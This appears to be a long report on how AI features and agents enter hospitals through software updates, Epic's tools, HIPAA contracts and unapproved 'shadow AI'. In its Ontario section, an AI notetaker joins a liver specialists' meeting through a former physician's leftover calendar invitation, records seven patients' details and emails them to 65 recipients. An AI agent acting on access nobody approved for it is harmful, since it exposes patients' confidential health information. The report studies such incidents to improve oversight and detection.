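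When a Claude model retains data, whether a hospital can use it with PHI can depend on how the hospital buys it. Anthropic's *Covered Models under a Business Associate Agreement (BAA)* includes Claude Fable 5 in the company's own HIPAA-ready chat, even though Anthropic keeps the data for 30 days. In Copilot, the same model falls outside Microsoft's DPA and so, presumably, outside its BAA. A doctor allowed to use Claude Fable 5 with PHI in Anthropic's chat could reasonably but wrongly assume that the permission extends to Copilot.

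Microsoft tells customers that a BAA does not ensure compliance and that they need their own internal processes. For example, a BAA may fully cover Copilot while a hospital's permissions let every employee search the psychiatric clinic's letters.

### What switching features off achieves

A supplier that signs a business associate agreement takes on legal duties under HIPAA, so it has its own reasons to keep protected health information out of features it can't yet support. OpenAI and Anthropic have mostly matched their default settings to their contracts. This is strong evidence that AI features don't have to arrive before anyone has considered the legal position.

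This is weaker evidence about the software that hospitals already have. A hospital has to choose a regulated workspace, and that choice normally prompts some review, whereas Microsoft and Google add AI to office software that the hospital chose years ago. They also have many customers with no PHI, for whom a default designed for hospitals would be a nuisance. But they could reasonably set a stricter default for customers that have told them they are subject to HIPAA.

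Switching features off also has drawbacks. A pharmacist whose search tool uses only OpenAI's index may not find a drug recall announced that morning. If the approved tool fails at such tasks often enough, some staff will probably use a personal account on their phone, which no BAA with the hospital covers.

### A clinic that receives an agent in an update

Suppose the heart clinic has a valid BAA with the supplier of its mail program. On 1 March an update adds an agent, switched on by default, that can search mail and send text to an outside translation service. On 10 March the secretary asks the agent to write to Thursday's patients in their preferred language. It finds six who prefer Spanish and sends their letters to the translation service, with their names and appointment times.

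The clinic did not violate HIPAA on 1 March merely because the agent was on. But before any PHI reached the agent, the clinic needed to know whether its BAA covered the agent and whom the translation service worked for, because HIPAA allows a supplier to handle PHI only once a BAA is in place.

Next, the clinic should update its risk analysis and evaluate its safeguards. That means deciding which staff may use the agent and which mailboxes it may search, and checking that the log records what the agent sent out. Under the minimum-necessary rule, the clinic should also ask whether the translation service needs the patients' names or whether the mail program could add them afterwards. It should record its answers. If this will take three weeks, it would be sensible to turn the agent off on the first day.

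If the clinic discovers the agent only after 10 March, it should stop using it, preserve the log and find out what happened. The result depends mainly on the translation service's contract.

| What the clinic finds | Result under HIPAA |
|---|---|
| The log shows that the agent sent no PHI to the translation service | No disclosure to that service. The clinic must still evaluate the agent if it keeps it. |
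| The BAA covers the agent, and the service is a subcontractor with a proper contract | HIPAA permits the disclosure if the clinic sent no more than necessary. The clinic may still have violated the Security Rule if it ignored the change. |
| The supplier uses the service without a proper contract | The supplier has violated its own duty and must report the incident. The law presumes a breach, and the clinic may have to notify patients. |
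| The clinic connected the service itself and has no BAA with it | The clinic has made an impermissible disclosure, and the law presumes a breach. |

In the last case, none of the exceptions seems to apply, because the translation service is outside the clinic and could have kept the letters. The clinic therefore has to work through the four factors. The letters contain names and appointment times, and a letter from a heart clinic suggests a heart condition. The service has its own duties under HIPAA because it handles PHI on the clinic's behalf, but it has not signed a BAA promising to protect the letters. It acquired the text, although perhaps no person read it.

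The fourth factor, mitigation, may then be decisive. If the service can show that it deleted each letter within seconds and kept no copy, and confirms this in writing, the clinic has a fair case that the probability of compromise is low. If the service's terms allow it to keep text for a month and let its staff check translation quality, the clinic will probably have to notify all six patients.

The default matters little here, since the same facts would decide the case if the clinic had switched the agent on. The default could affect the penalty, because HIPAA penalties are heavier for wilful neglect than for a violation the clinic could not reasonably have known about. A clinic that never received the notice would be in a better position than one that received it and didn't read it. The clinic violated HIPAA by sending the six letters without a BAA, even if it shows that they were probably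 not compromised. The four-factor assessment decides only whether the clinic has to tell the patients.

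## AI features supplied inside hospital record systems

Hospitals keep most of their patient information in an electronic health record, which doctors use to read charts and order treatment and billing staff use to prepare claims. An AI agent there can reach far more patient data than one in the heart clinic's mail program, and its mistakes can affect treatment as well as privacy. Epic, the largest supplier of these systems to US hospitals, has released a series of AI tools for clinicians, patients and billing staff since August 2025. It has generally let each hospital decide whether to turn them on.

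### Who sets the date of an update

Epic's customers have more say over which version they run than tenants of Microsoft's office suite, for whom Microsoft decides. Epic issues a new version every quarter, and hospitals install it on different dates. Northwestern Medicine's *June 23 Quarterly Release* (2024) told staff at the Chicago health system that it would move to Epic's February 2024 version in late June, about four months after the date in the version's name. A hospital can use a gap like that, much longer than the 30 days on Microsoft's Deferred track, for testing.

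Hospitals can also install a version and adopt its features in separate steps. Hackensack Meridian Health, a New Jersey health system, scheduled an Epic update for 3 November 2024 and a further set of features, meant to match Epic's recommended practices, for 11 November. According to HMH Maestro's *Quarterly Update/Downtime and Epic Refuel Notification for November 2024* (2024), two weeks before each quarterly update, staff would see notices tailored to the parts of Epic they use.

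Upgrade notices are for training, and staff can easily miss them. Catholic Health's *Upgrade November 12* (2025) explains that the notification disappears if the user carries on with other work. This is adequate for announcing that a button has moved, but it is a poor way to tell a doctor that software has begun summarising charts, so the hospital needs to decide whether to use that feature well before the notice appears.

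Smaller institutions may not control when AI features are installed. Epic lets a large customer extend its own system to a nearby hospital or practice, and the large customer's IT staff then handle installation and support. A rural clinic with this arrangement probably gets whatever features the larger institution chooses, when it chooses to install them, so an optional feature can seem to the clinic much like one that is on by default.

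### Art, Penny and Emmie

Epic groups much of its AI under three names: Art for clinicians, Penny for billing staff and Emmie for patients. *What's coming in Epic*, a list of releases from August 2025 in Becker's Hospital Review, shows some of their functions as already available and others as due over the following months. Epic has since added tools that let hospitals build their own agents.

| Tool | Who uses it | What it does | Timing |
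|---|---|---|---|
| Art | Clinicians | Drafts replies to patients' messages and picks out information from the chart | Both available by August 2025; a conversational search of the whole chart planned for 2026 |
| Penny | Billing staff | Drafts appeals when an insurer refuses to pay for outpatient care | Available by August 2025 |
| Emmie | Patients | Answers questions in MyChart, Epic's patient portal | Sutter Health went live first, in 2026 |
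| Agent Factory | Hospital staff | Builds agents without programming | General release planned for 2027 |
| Curiosity | Clinicians and planners | Predicts outcomes such as stroke or a return to hospital | About 20 organisations were validating it in August 2026 |

Many of these functions are more like the drafting tool in the heart clinic than like an agent. Penny writes an appeal, and a billing clerk can read it before it goes to the insurer. But a patient who asks Emmie a question at night presumably reads the answer before anyone at the hospital does.

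The functions closer to the definition of an agent are newer. In October 2026 Epic announced Connectors, which lets Art, Penny, Emmie and agents built in Agent Factory find information and carry out tasks in other companies' applications (Landi, 2026, *Epic launches Connectors to link its AI tools with third-party apps*). Developers will be able to distribute ready-made connectors through Epic's catalogue from March 2027. A hospital that turns on a connector involves another company, so it has to ask the same questions about a BAA as the clinic with the translation service.

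Epic also plans to let outside agents into its software. *Epic plans incoming and outgoing AI-agent connections for 2027* (Deans, 2026) reports that the company will support traffic in both directions through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for AI applications to reach data and tools. Antonia Papajani, who leads Epic's relations with other developers, gave no month for the incoming connections and did not specify what outside agents could do. Brendan Keeler, a consultant on the same panel, argued that what the agents can do matters more than the protocol. If Epic exposes a function for reading appointments but none for changing them, an agent that uses MCP can only read them. Keeler added that software that uses the screen as a person would, like Copilot Cowork in a browser, can sometimes do more.

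### Most features wait for the hospital

The best evidence that Epic's AI features are off by default is that Epic urges hospitals to turn them on. For its Launchpad programme, the company picked ten generative AI features, meaning ones that write text. Sean McGunigal of Epic described them as features that "we think every organization really should turn on basically immediately", according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic introduces Launchpad to fuel faster generative AI adoption among providers*. At the time, 377 customers, a little over half, were using at least one of Epic's generative features, and 180 were using the one that drafts replies to patients.

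Hospitals describe choosing which AI features to use and when. Penn State Health signed up for Epic's full set of AI tools ahead of a move to Epic planned for late 2026. *Health systems begin activating Epic's new features*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that Penn State Health was still deciding which tools to use on the first day and which to leave until later. Tallahassee Memorial HealthCare in Florida adopted Epic but delayed using AI so that staff could first learn the system and come to trust its data.

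AI features in the software that holds a hospital's most sensitive information appear to be off by default in most cases, and the hospital can take months to decide whether to turn them on. This counts against the general claim that AI reaches regulated workplaces before anyone there can examine it.

Epic's voluntary Honor Roll programme gives health systems financial incentives to adopt its recommended practices and latest features, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *10 Epic updates in 30 days*. These incentives may appeal to a chief financial officer even when a safety committee considers a tool untested. Epic encourages new customers more strongly. Nick Frenzer, an Epic executive in charge of installations, told Becker's Hospital Review in *What's new with Epic EHR installs?* that Epic puts generative AI at the forefront so that hospitals go live with it on day one. Those hospitals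 have agreed to it, but they are also replacing the software for every ward at once, which makes it a bad time to study one summary tool.

The push seems to have worked. According to HIT Consultant, Epic said at a 2026 conference that more than 85% of its customers were using its AI. That figure may include older predictive models, so it is not strictly comparable with the earlier figure for generative features.

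One source, Idem Labs' *Activated, Not Audited* (2026), contradicts this picture, putting the share of hospital AI deployments that arrive by default at 70 to 80 percent. Idem Labs argues for independent evaluation of these tools, so it has a reason to stress how little hospitals examine them. The figure is also hard to reconcile with what Epic's customers describe, unless "default" includes features that a hospital switches on under an existing contract. That reading is plausible because Idem Labs contrasts these deployments with how hospitals used to acquire technology. The figure would then mainly reflect how hospitals buy these tools, with little bearing on who switches them on.

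Idem Labs estimates that about half of US non-federal acute care hospitals were using generative AI inside their record systems by the end of 2025. By June 2026, staff were calling up Epic's chart summaries more than 16 million times a month, nearly three times as often as the previous November. A hospital decides once to activate the feature, and its doctors may then rely on it thousands of times.

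### What an existing supplier saves

A hospital that wants help with appeal letters can buy a separate product or turn on Penny, Epic's built-in AI tool. A separate product needs a new contract, a business associate agreement (BAA), a security review of its maker and a connection to the record system. With Penny, the hospital already has the contract and the BAA, and the patient data is already in Epic. Chris Belmont, interim chief information officer at Tallahassee Memorial, told Becker's Hospital Review that keeping up with Epic's tools was the biggest worry, but "a nice problem to have rather than chasing spot solutions" (*Health systems navigate Epic's growing AI portfolio*).

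A hospital that chooses Epic's AI tool can reasonably avoid repeating a security review, because Epic already holds every chart. But Epic has some influence over how much work a hospital avoids by choosing its tool, because a rival product has to connect to Epic's software. STAT, a health news site, has reported complaints from outside developers and hospitals that they struggled to get the access or help they needed. Seth Howard, Epic's head of research and development, replied that patients and health systems decide which applications connect, and that Epic "can't be the gatekeepers of every application". Papajani said it was difficult to address anonymous complaints without details. If the complaints are fair, some hospitals choose Epic's tool because the alternative is slow to connect, regardless of which product is better.

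The existing contract also covers only some of the questions a hospital needs to ask. Epic's tools can run on other companies' models, and a timeline in McGunigal's *Developing and Deploying AI in Healthcare* includes support for OpenAI's GPT-4, so the hospital should still ask which subcontractors handle the text. Someone also has to compare chart summaries with the charts, because no contract can establish whether a summary will include what a cardiologist needs to know, such as that a colleague stopped the patient's blood thinner yesterday.

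### How many hospitals test what they are given

Paige Nong and colleagues published the best-known figures on such testing in the journal *Health Affairs* in January 2025. The figures come from the American Hospital Association's 2023 survey of non-federal hospitals, so they predate everything Epic has released since August 2025. They cover predictive models, which estimate things like a patient's risk of deteriorating or missing an appointment.

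Nong and colleagues found that 65% of hospitals used predictive models, and that 79% of those got models from the supplier of their record system. Of the hospitals using models, 61% had tested them for accuracy on their own patients' data and 44% had tested them for bias.

Hospitals were more likely to test their AI models if they built the models themselves, were richer, or belonged to a larger system. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* compares hospitals that developed their own models with those that used an algorithm from their record supplier. The difference is consistent with the worry that hospitals scrutinize a tool less when it comes from a familiar supplier, but it doesn't prove that the supplier's involvement is the cause, because a hospital able to build a model already employs people who know how to test one.

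The study measured whether hospitals tested their AI tools, so it cannot show whether patients were harmed at hospitals that did not. Its percentages also do not apply to generative tools. A hospital can check a sepsis score against its records of who developed sepsis, but a chart summary has no single right answer, so someone with clinical training has to read both the chart and the summary and judge what is missing.

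Epic's AI Trust and Assurance Suite is open-source software that lets a hospital test Epic's models, or anyone else's, on its own patients' data. Epic has also added a tool for assessing AI-written patient summaries. It is a little awkward for a supplier to provide the test for its own product, but the concern is smaller because other people can inspect open-source code. Christopher Longhurst of UC San Diego Health welcomed the plan and said the health system would use the software in its own reviews, according to UC San Diego Health's *Epic plans to launch AI validation software for healthcare organizations*. Unlike a large academic institution such as UC San Diego Health, a hospital with no data analyst would have nobody to run the software.

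In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, published joint guidance on using AI responsibly. They advise hospitals to find out how a supplier validated a tool, check it in the setting where staff will use it, and keep monitoring it, with most attention to tools that influence care. Of these steps, monitoring best addresses software updates, because a supplier can replace a model after the hospital has tested it. The two bodies issued the guidance as voluntary, so ignoring it would not in itself put a hospital's accreditation at risk.

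### The end of the federal disclosure rule

A hospital that follows the guidance needs information from its supplier, and a federal rule has guaranteed some of it since January 2025. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the part of HHS that certifies record software, issued the rule. Certification is voluntary for suppliers, but hospitals rely on it to take part in Medicare's interoperability programmes. If a certified product included a predictive tool, the supplier had to show users 31 facts about the tool, including who had paid for it, what data it had learned from, how well it performed and its known limits. The supplier also had to manage the tool's risks.

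ONC's final rule, known as HTI-5, abolishes both duties. ONC released it on 26 October 2026, and GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services* (2026) gives 28 December as the main effective date, so suppliers must keep disclosing until then. Pennic's *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (2026) lists the removed provisions, including the suppliers' duty to keep reviewing and updating both the facts and their risk management.

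ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the information during care, that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety is a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal rule against discrimination. HHS expects HTI-5 to save $1.55 billion, but that total covers the whole rule, which removes 14 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and revises seven more. The EHR Association (2026), which represents record suppliers, said it was pleased with several of the changes but did not mention AI.

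A large majority of public commenters opposed the removal, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). Some pointed out that the main readers of the model information were the hospital's governance, purchasing and safety teams, and I think their argument is the stronger one. The committee that decides whether to turn a model on needs to study its training data only once, and has time to because Epic's features are usually off by default, whereas a doctor on a night shift would not study it at all. Nonalgorithmic adds that many tools inside the record fall outside the FDA's device review, which leaves a gap in one of the protections ONC relied on.

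From 28 December, a hospital will have a right to this information only if its contract provides one. Suppliers may well keep publishing it, because large customers will ask for it. The change also matters less for agents than for predictive models, because ONC wrote the disclosure requirement for tools such as sepsis alerts. It may never have covered software that drafts a letter to an insurer.

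In its final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), ONC says it plans to favour connections that "move beyond read-only interactions" and expects newer standards such as MCP to play a part. Under that policy, outside software could increasingly change records as well as read them, while suppliers would have to explain less to hospitals about the predictive tools in their record systems.

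Hospitals will also have to do more of the monitoring themselves. Nonalgorithmic recommends that they record how often staff override a tool, and cites Medicare's trial of AI in prior authorisation, the process of approving a treatment before paying for it. In Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and human review of the rest raised the total to 84%. Reviewers therefore approved more than half of the requests that the AI had not. Calculating that share requires a record of both the AI's decisions and the reviewers'.

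### Hospitals that cannot test everything

Small hospitals can object that they lack the staff to review every AI feature. Epic has more than 150 uses of generative AI live or in development, according to McGunigal's slides. An analyst who spent one day on each would need about 30 working weeks, and the next quarterly versions would arrive before the review was finished. In a news release quoted in Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals fall short evaluating AI biases, study suggests*, Nong said that hospitals with fewer resources buy models "off the shelf", which may not suit their patients. When HHS asked the health sector about AI, respondents wanted help evaluating and governing AI tools, according to Olsen (2026), *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information*.

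The reply is a good argument against requiring every hospital to test every feature, but a much weaker one for turning on untested features. If features are off by default, a hospital with one analyst can activate two a year and test both.

A small hospital can also rely on some of the testing done by larger ones. A larger hospital's check of Penny's appeal letters should be useful elsewhere, because insurers' refusals are much the same from town to town and a clerk can catch a bad letter. But a tool that predicts strokes may fail for a rural population older than the one in the original test, and the staff who act on the score cannot tell from reading it that it is wrong. A small hospital should save its own testing time for tools like this.

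Agent Factory could make this harder to manage. Healthcare IT Leaders' *Epic UGM 2026* notes that operational teams will be able to configure agents themselves, starting from about 120 existing capabilities, without waiting for a data science project. The billing office might then build an agent that checks insurance cover while the admissions desk builds another that does the same check by different rules. Prakash and colleagues call this "agent sprawl". Epic's default will then give the hospital little protection, because the hospital's own staff will be adding the agents. The hospital will have to decide who may build an agent and who must check it before it works with patients' records.

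## An unapproved notetaker in an Ontario hospital, and how common shadow AI is

An agent can also enter a hospital without a software supplier or administrator putting it there. On 23 September 2024, an AI notetaker called Otter.ai joined an online meeting of liver specialists at an Ontario hospital, recorded their discussion of seven patients and emailed out a summary. The hospital had never approved the tool, which was acting for a physician who had left 15 months earlier and did not attend the meeting.

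The fullest account is *IPC response to hospital privacy breach involving an AI scribes tool* (2025), a letter from the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario to the hospital, whose name is not public. Its facts come from the hospital's own report.

### How the notetaker joined

Otter.ai turns speech into text and summarises it. It works with Zoom, Google Meet and Microsoft Teams, and can search a user's calendar for meetings to join. Scassa, in *Agentic AI transcription tool triggers health information data breach*, calls it the physician's AI agent because it can join a meeting, transcribe it and share the results without the user doing anything.

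While he worked at the hospital, the physician used a personal email address for the meeting group, against hospital policy. When he left in June 2023, the hospital deactivated his work account, but the invitation stayed in his personal calendar and the organiser never took him off the list. In September 2024 he installed Otter.ai on his own device and gave it access to that calendar. It found the link to the liver meeting and joined without notice.

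The hospital discovered the recording when Otter.ai emailed the summary and access to the full transcript, which included the patients' names, sex, diagnoses and treatment. As far as the hospital knows, the tool did not use any other hospital invitation in the physician's calendar.

The automatic email spread the information, but it also alerted the hospital to the recording. If Otter.ai had sent the summary only to the physician, the hospital might still not know about it.

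### Where the chain could have broken

| When | What happened | What would have stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| Before June 2023 | The physician used a personal address for the meeting group | An organiser who invited only hospital addresses |
| June 2023 | The physician left but stayed on the invitation | A departure checklist that covered calendar invitations |
| June 2023 to September 2024 | The invitation remained in a former employee's calendar | An occasional check of the list |
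| September 2024 | The physician gave Otter.ai access to the calendar | Deleting the old invitation first, or keeping the tool out of that calendar |
| Start of the meeting | The tool joined through the link | A lobby in which the host admits each participant |
| During the meeting | Nobody removed the tool | Someone checking the participants before discussing patients |
| After the meeting | The tool emailed its summary | Turning off automatic sharing, if the physician could do so |

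The first three failures have nothing to do with AI. For more than a year after he left, the physician could have clicked the link and joined these meetings, but according to Scassa he attended none of them. The agent then used the access he had never used. Copilot creates the same problem when it finds a forgotten personnel file in an open folder.

It is unclear whether the physician chose automatic joining and sharing or left Otter.ai's defaults in place. Scassa warns that employees may not know all of a tool's functions or default settings. In that respect, a personal account can be riskier than an office suite, where at least one administrator is responsible for knowing those functions and settings.

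The hospital has since blocked Otter.ai and similar tools on its network. This should stop a doctor from using one on the ward, but it would not have stopped a former employee's tool from joining from outside. The hospital also added AI to its privacy training, though a former employee would not take the new course. The physician had completed the training in 2021 and 2022, before it covered AI.

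Two other measures would have worked in September 2024. The hospital now tells staff to check the participant list and remove unapproved AI tools before they discuss patients. The commissioner's office also recommended a mandatory lobby for every online meeting about patients. The lobby is the stronger control because a notetaker that a busy host forgets to check stays outside the meeting instead of recording it. But admitting people one by one from a list of 65 takes effort at the start of every meeting, and some hosts will begin admitting everyone without checking.

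### Recovering the summary and telling the patients

The recipient list had 65 names. The hospital told everyone who had attended the meeting or received the email to delete the email, and 53 people replied that they had either done so or never received it. The number who received the summary is therefore uncertain. *AI bot recorded doctors' meeting, sent patient info* (Hannay, 2025) reported that some recipients should not have had access to the information.

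The other 12, almost a fifth of the list, appeared to have left the hospital. The physician may therefore not have been the only former colleague still invited, although some of the 12 could have left after the meeting. The commissioner's office told the hospital to delete the message from their hospital mailboxes and to contact anyone who had received it at an outside address. The hospital controlled those mailboxes, so it could have deleted the message without waiting for a reply.

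Getting Otter.ai's own copy of the recording deleted was harder. The physician confirmed that he had removed hospital material from his accounts and devices, but he did not respond when the hospital told him to ask Otter.ai to delete the recording. More than a year after the meeting, the hospital had no confirmation that the company had deleted anything. The commissioner's office said the hospital should have asked Otter.ai itself, and recommended a breach protocol under which its privacy staff contact such companies directly and immediately. An approved supplier would have had a contract with the hospital that probably required it to delete data on request, but the hospital had no such contract with Otter.ai and relied on a former employee to ask.

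The hospital reported the breach to the commissioner on 17 December 2024, 85 days after the meeting, and wrote to five of the patients the same day. The other two had died, so the hospital sent one letter to an estate trustee and placed the other in the patient's electronic record because that patient had no known trustee. A US hospital that noticed Otter.ai's email promptly but took as long to report would have missed HIPAA's limit of 60 days from discovery. In its letter, the Ontario regulator did not criticise the delay.

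### What Ontario's law required

Ontario's Personal Health Information Protection Act (PHIPA) makes a hospital the "custodian" of its patients' information. According to Scassa, a custodian may not share that information with third parties, or use recordings to train another company's AI, without the patient's express consent.

Some AI services promise to train only on "de-identified" data. Scassa points out that a company may define the term more loosely than PHIPA does. PHIPA requires the custodian to remove names, ID numbers and anything else that could foreseeably identify the patient in combination with other information. A transcript about an unusual liver disease in a patient at a particular hospital might fail that test even with every name deleted.

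The hospital's new training warns staff of fines of up to $200,000 for individuals and $1,000,000 for organisations. The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario told the hospital to add there that PHIPA also allows administrative penalties, but announced none in this case. The office made eight recommendations in all, asked for an update by 27 January 2026 and reserved the right to reopen the matter. Carters' *Provincial Regulator Weighs in on AI Transcription Tools After Hospital Privacy Breach* (2026) advises charities and other non-profits to tighten their departure procedures and meeting practices.

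The regulator recommended that the hospital make clear that staff must use only hospital-approved devices for work, including to attend meetings. This may be difficult, because a specialist who joins from home on a personal laptop would break the rule, and a hospital that enforced it would have to issue many more computers. The regulator also recommended auditing the departure process for everything that people who have left can still access, including calendar invitations. That would cost much less and would have prevented this breach.

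The hospital already had an AI governance committee that oversaw how it bought and used AI tools. The regulator recommended that the hospital check its framework against the regulator's guidance on AI notetakers for doctors, which Minutti (2025) had presented that April in *AI in Ontario's Health Sector*. But nobody had proposed this notetaker, so a committee that reviews proposed tools would not have seen it.

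The documented harm is that seven patients' information went to colleagues, former colleagues and a company with no right to it. Nobody has reported that a recipient misused it.

### A personal tool and a supplied one

Otter.ai joined the meeting because a physician who no longer worked at the hospital had installed it on a personal device. It did not come through a software update from the hospital's suppliers, so the breach is not evidence that default-on features leak patient information. The hospital also could not have given a former employee an approved tool, so the breach doesn't support the argument that a supplied agent would have been safer because staff would have used it instead.

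If the physician had instead used a supplied agent, such as Copilot through his work account, he would have lost access to it when the hospital closed the account in June 2023.

The two routes share a weakness in how organisations grant access. Someone at the hospital gave a person permission to join a meeting or open a folder, which made sense at the time. Later the person acquired an agent, or a supplier added one, and the agent inherited the permission. Nobody responsible for patient confidentiality decided in either case that software should have it.

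Staff and managers may not see much difference between the routes either. For *From Frontier to Shadow AI*, Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues (2026) interviewed 32 managers and executives at 27 Australian communications, energy and water organisations about unapproved AI. Several described AI features that appeared in approved software before anyone had assessed them. One said that "vendors were effectively turning [features] on", and another said that this left security staff at a disadvantage. This is direct testimony that updates can arrive before review in regulated organisations. But it comes from a few interviews, and the paper doesn't count the features or report how long they stayed unreviewed. None of the organisations was a hospital, law firm or bank.

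### How many people use unapproved tools

The most direct figures for US hospitals come from an online survey that CITE Research ran in December 2025 for Wolters Kluwer (2026), a publisher and software company. Half of the 518 respondents were care providers and half were administrators. The company announced that 40% had encountered an unauthorised AI tool in their organisation and that "nearly 20 percent" admitted using one.

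The users are separate from the 40%, although that wording suggests they are part of it. According to EMARKETER's *Unapproved AI use in hospitals grows as doctors seek faster workflows*, the 40% had seen a tool without using it. Fierce Healthcare's *57% of healthcare professionals have encountered or used unauthorized AI tools* puts the share of users at 17% (15% of doctors and 19% of administrators). The 57% in its headline is the sum of the two groups.

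One respondent in ten had used an unauthorised tool for direct patient care. If that means a tenth of everyone surveyed, it is about 52 people, or more than half of those who had used such a tool. This is the survey's most worrying figure but also one of its least informative, because "direct patient care" could mean anything from checking a drug dose to rewording a leaflet. The published figures do not show how many people entered patient information or how many of the tools were agents.

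The 40% also doesn't measure the share of hospitals with a problem, since fifty employees may all have seen the same colleague using the same chatbot. The 17% could well be too low, because people who break their employer's rules may not admit it in a survey.

Wolters Kluwer sells AI tools to hospitals, so it benefits if they conclude that their staff are turning to unsafe alternatives. In the announcement, one of its executives urges leaders to make sure that staff use only "validated, secure, enterprise-ready" tools. The company's figures may still be accurate, but they come from a small online sample, so the four-point difference between doctors and administrators is not established.

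IBM's annual study of data breaches reports much larger numbers, but it covers only organisations that suffered a breach. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, carried out the latest study, which IBM (2026) sponsored and analysed, and published on 29 July. It covers 602 organisations breached between March 2025 and February 2026. ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026) reports that 43% of the sample had security incidents involving shadow AI, up from 20% a year earlier. Breaches involving shadow AI cost $5.39 million on average, compared with $4.99 million for all breaches.

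Every organisation in the study had already had a breach, so the 43% does not measure how often shadow AI leads to one. An incident that "involves" shadow AI may also have had another cause. About half of those incidents led to data loss or compromise. IBM draws a new sample each year, so the increase does not show that the same companies got worse. Ponemon did not use a statistical sample, and the companies reported their own failings.

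The share of companies in the study that regularly audited for unapproved tools fell from 34% to 29%, which is some reason to doubt that part of the increase came from companies looking harder for them. Shadow AI probably did become more common among breached companies, but this kind of sample can't support a conclusion as precise as a doubling in one year.

Alston & Bird (2026) summarises another of IBM's results by saying that 68% of breached organisations lacked policies to oversee AI or manage shadow AI. ComplexDiscovery's breakdown is less alarming. Of the whole sample, 35% had no policy, down from 41%, and 33% were still writing one. IBM sells the kind of security products the study favours, and it advertises some of them beneath its own summary, *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026).

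### Finding unapproved agents on work computers

Surveys depend on what people admit. In November 2026, Canale and Soulis tested whether an organisation could instead find unapproved agents by inspecting its own Windows computers (*Detecting Shadow AI*, 2026).

An agent is hard to recognise from its behaviour alone. If one script sends a file to an AI service and runs the commands it gets back, and another does the same with an ordinary web service, the two look identical on the computer. Canale and Soulis call the second script a "behavioural twin" and argue that every agent has one. A detector therefore has to identify which service the program is contacting.

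Their open-source program, Agent Detector, combines several clues to find AI agents. It checks which programs contact known AI services and whether those programs also run commands, then looks at settings files, installed software and Windows' record of what has run. Its catalogue covers 39 tools and 184 AI service addresses. The program is meant to run every hour, and it does not read the content of anyone's work. When it finds an agent, it shows the user a notice to acknowledge but does not block anything.

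Canale and Soulis tested Agent Detector on 12 artificial agents, three other AI components and nine harmless workloads, repeating each test five times on one computer. For comparison, they tried two simple rules based only on behaviour, and both wrongly flagged every harmless workload that behaved like an agent. Agent Detector flagged none of these, and it detected every agent in most of the runs. A scan took about 0.15 seconds, so hourly scans should not noticeably slow a ward computer.

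The program can miss an agent that is inactive during a scan. About one scan in three caught an agent that ran only intermittently. If the scans were independent, eight hourly scans would catch such an agent at least once on about 96% of working days. A hospital should expect a lower rate because real scans are not independent. For example, an agent that runs only at lunchtime may escape all of them.

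The same two people built Agent Detector and designed its test, and they acknowledge that the test is too small to rank detectors. The test shows that a hospital can find some unapproved agents without reading its employees' files, but not what share of agents the program would find on 5,000 real computers. Agent Detector would have missed the Ontario notetaker, because the physician had installed it on a device the hospital did not manage.

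Canale and Soulis believe such tools are becoming urgent because agents can create further unapproved software, such as scripts and scheduled tasks. In their model, the total grows exponentially once this software multiplies faster than the organisation retires it. They state that the model is not a measurement, and there is little sign so far of such growth in regulated organisations. The managers whom Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues interviewed between December 2025 and April 2026 reported plenty of unapproved chatbots but no unapproved agents. This is only mildly reassuring, because managers can report only what they know about, and the Ontario hospital did not know about the notetaker until the software sent an email.

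### Whether approved tools replace unapproved ones

Many organisations provide an approved AI tool in the belief that staff will then give up private ones. In the Australian interviews, this was a dominant way of dealing with shadow AI, and the approved tool was usually Microsoft Copilot. One manager expected that "by giving people a common tool, they'll use shadow AI less".

In the same interviews, managers thought approved tools reduced the risk, but staff kept using public ones alongside them, especially where the approved tool lacked a function or was harder to reach. Habit mattered too, since many people had started with ChatGPT before their employer offered anything. Scassa similarly says that doctors may stay with a tool they already know even when the hospital has a safer one.

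A much larger survey is consistent with this. Canale and Soulis cite a 2025 study of 48,000 people worldwide, in which 58% of employees regularly used AI for work. Free public tools were more common (70%) than tools from the employer (42%). These figures add up to 112%, so if both describe the same employees, at least 12% used both kinds. For them, the approved tool had not fully replaced the public one, though it may have reduced its use.

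None of this measures what happens when an approved tool arrives. No before-and-after study has turned up, nor has any comparison of similar workplaces with and without an approved tool. The evidence is managers' impressions and surveys taken at a single point in time, which is weaker than a good correlation. In its report on the hospital survey, Wolters Kluwer says staff experiment with generic tools because they lack guidance or approved tools. This is plausible, but testing it would require comparing staff who had an approved tool with staff who did not, and the survey's headline figures don't separate the two groups.

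A hospital could run a fair test by giving Copilot to half its departments, making the rest wait three months, and counting uploads to public chatbots from both groups before and after. Some organisations already collect this kind of data. One in the Australian study recorded more than 1,300 data loss prevention (DLP) events in a month, and another found "a huge volume of documents" going into ChatGPT. The count would miss uploads from personal phones, so the hospital would also need to ask staff about those.

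It would also have to avoid changing two things at once. Several of the Australian organisations blocked public tools only after they had supplied an approved one. If use of public tools then fell, nobody could tell whether that was because staff preferred the approved tool or because they could no longer access the others.

It is unclear whether banning public tools works better. Only one of the 27 organisations reported no shadow AI, and it credited an early and comprehensive block. Other managers doubted that blocking could succeed, because people can switch to their own devices, which the employer can't monitor. The block may have kept shadow AI off that organisation's network without stopping employees from using it on their phones.

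Which models an approved tool offers may matter more than whether there is an approved tool. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues describe an organisation that answers requests for ChatGPT or Claude by telling staff they can turn on some of those models in Copilot. An employee who has a private Claude account because Claude writes better code has little reason to switch to a Copilot without Claude. A hospital that refuses Claude over data location should consider what those employees will use instead.

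### Microsoft's controls on outside notetakers

Microsoft has begun to give Teams customers a control that might have stopped the Ontario recording. Microsoft (2026) announced in March that Teams would detect other companies' notetakers as they tried to join a meeting and label them for the organiser. It later postponed the expected end of the rollout from mid-September to the end of October.

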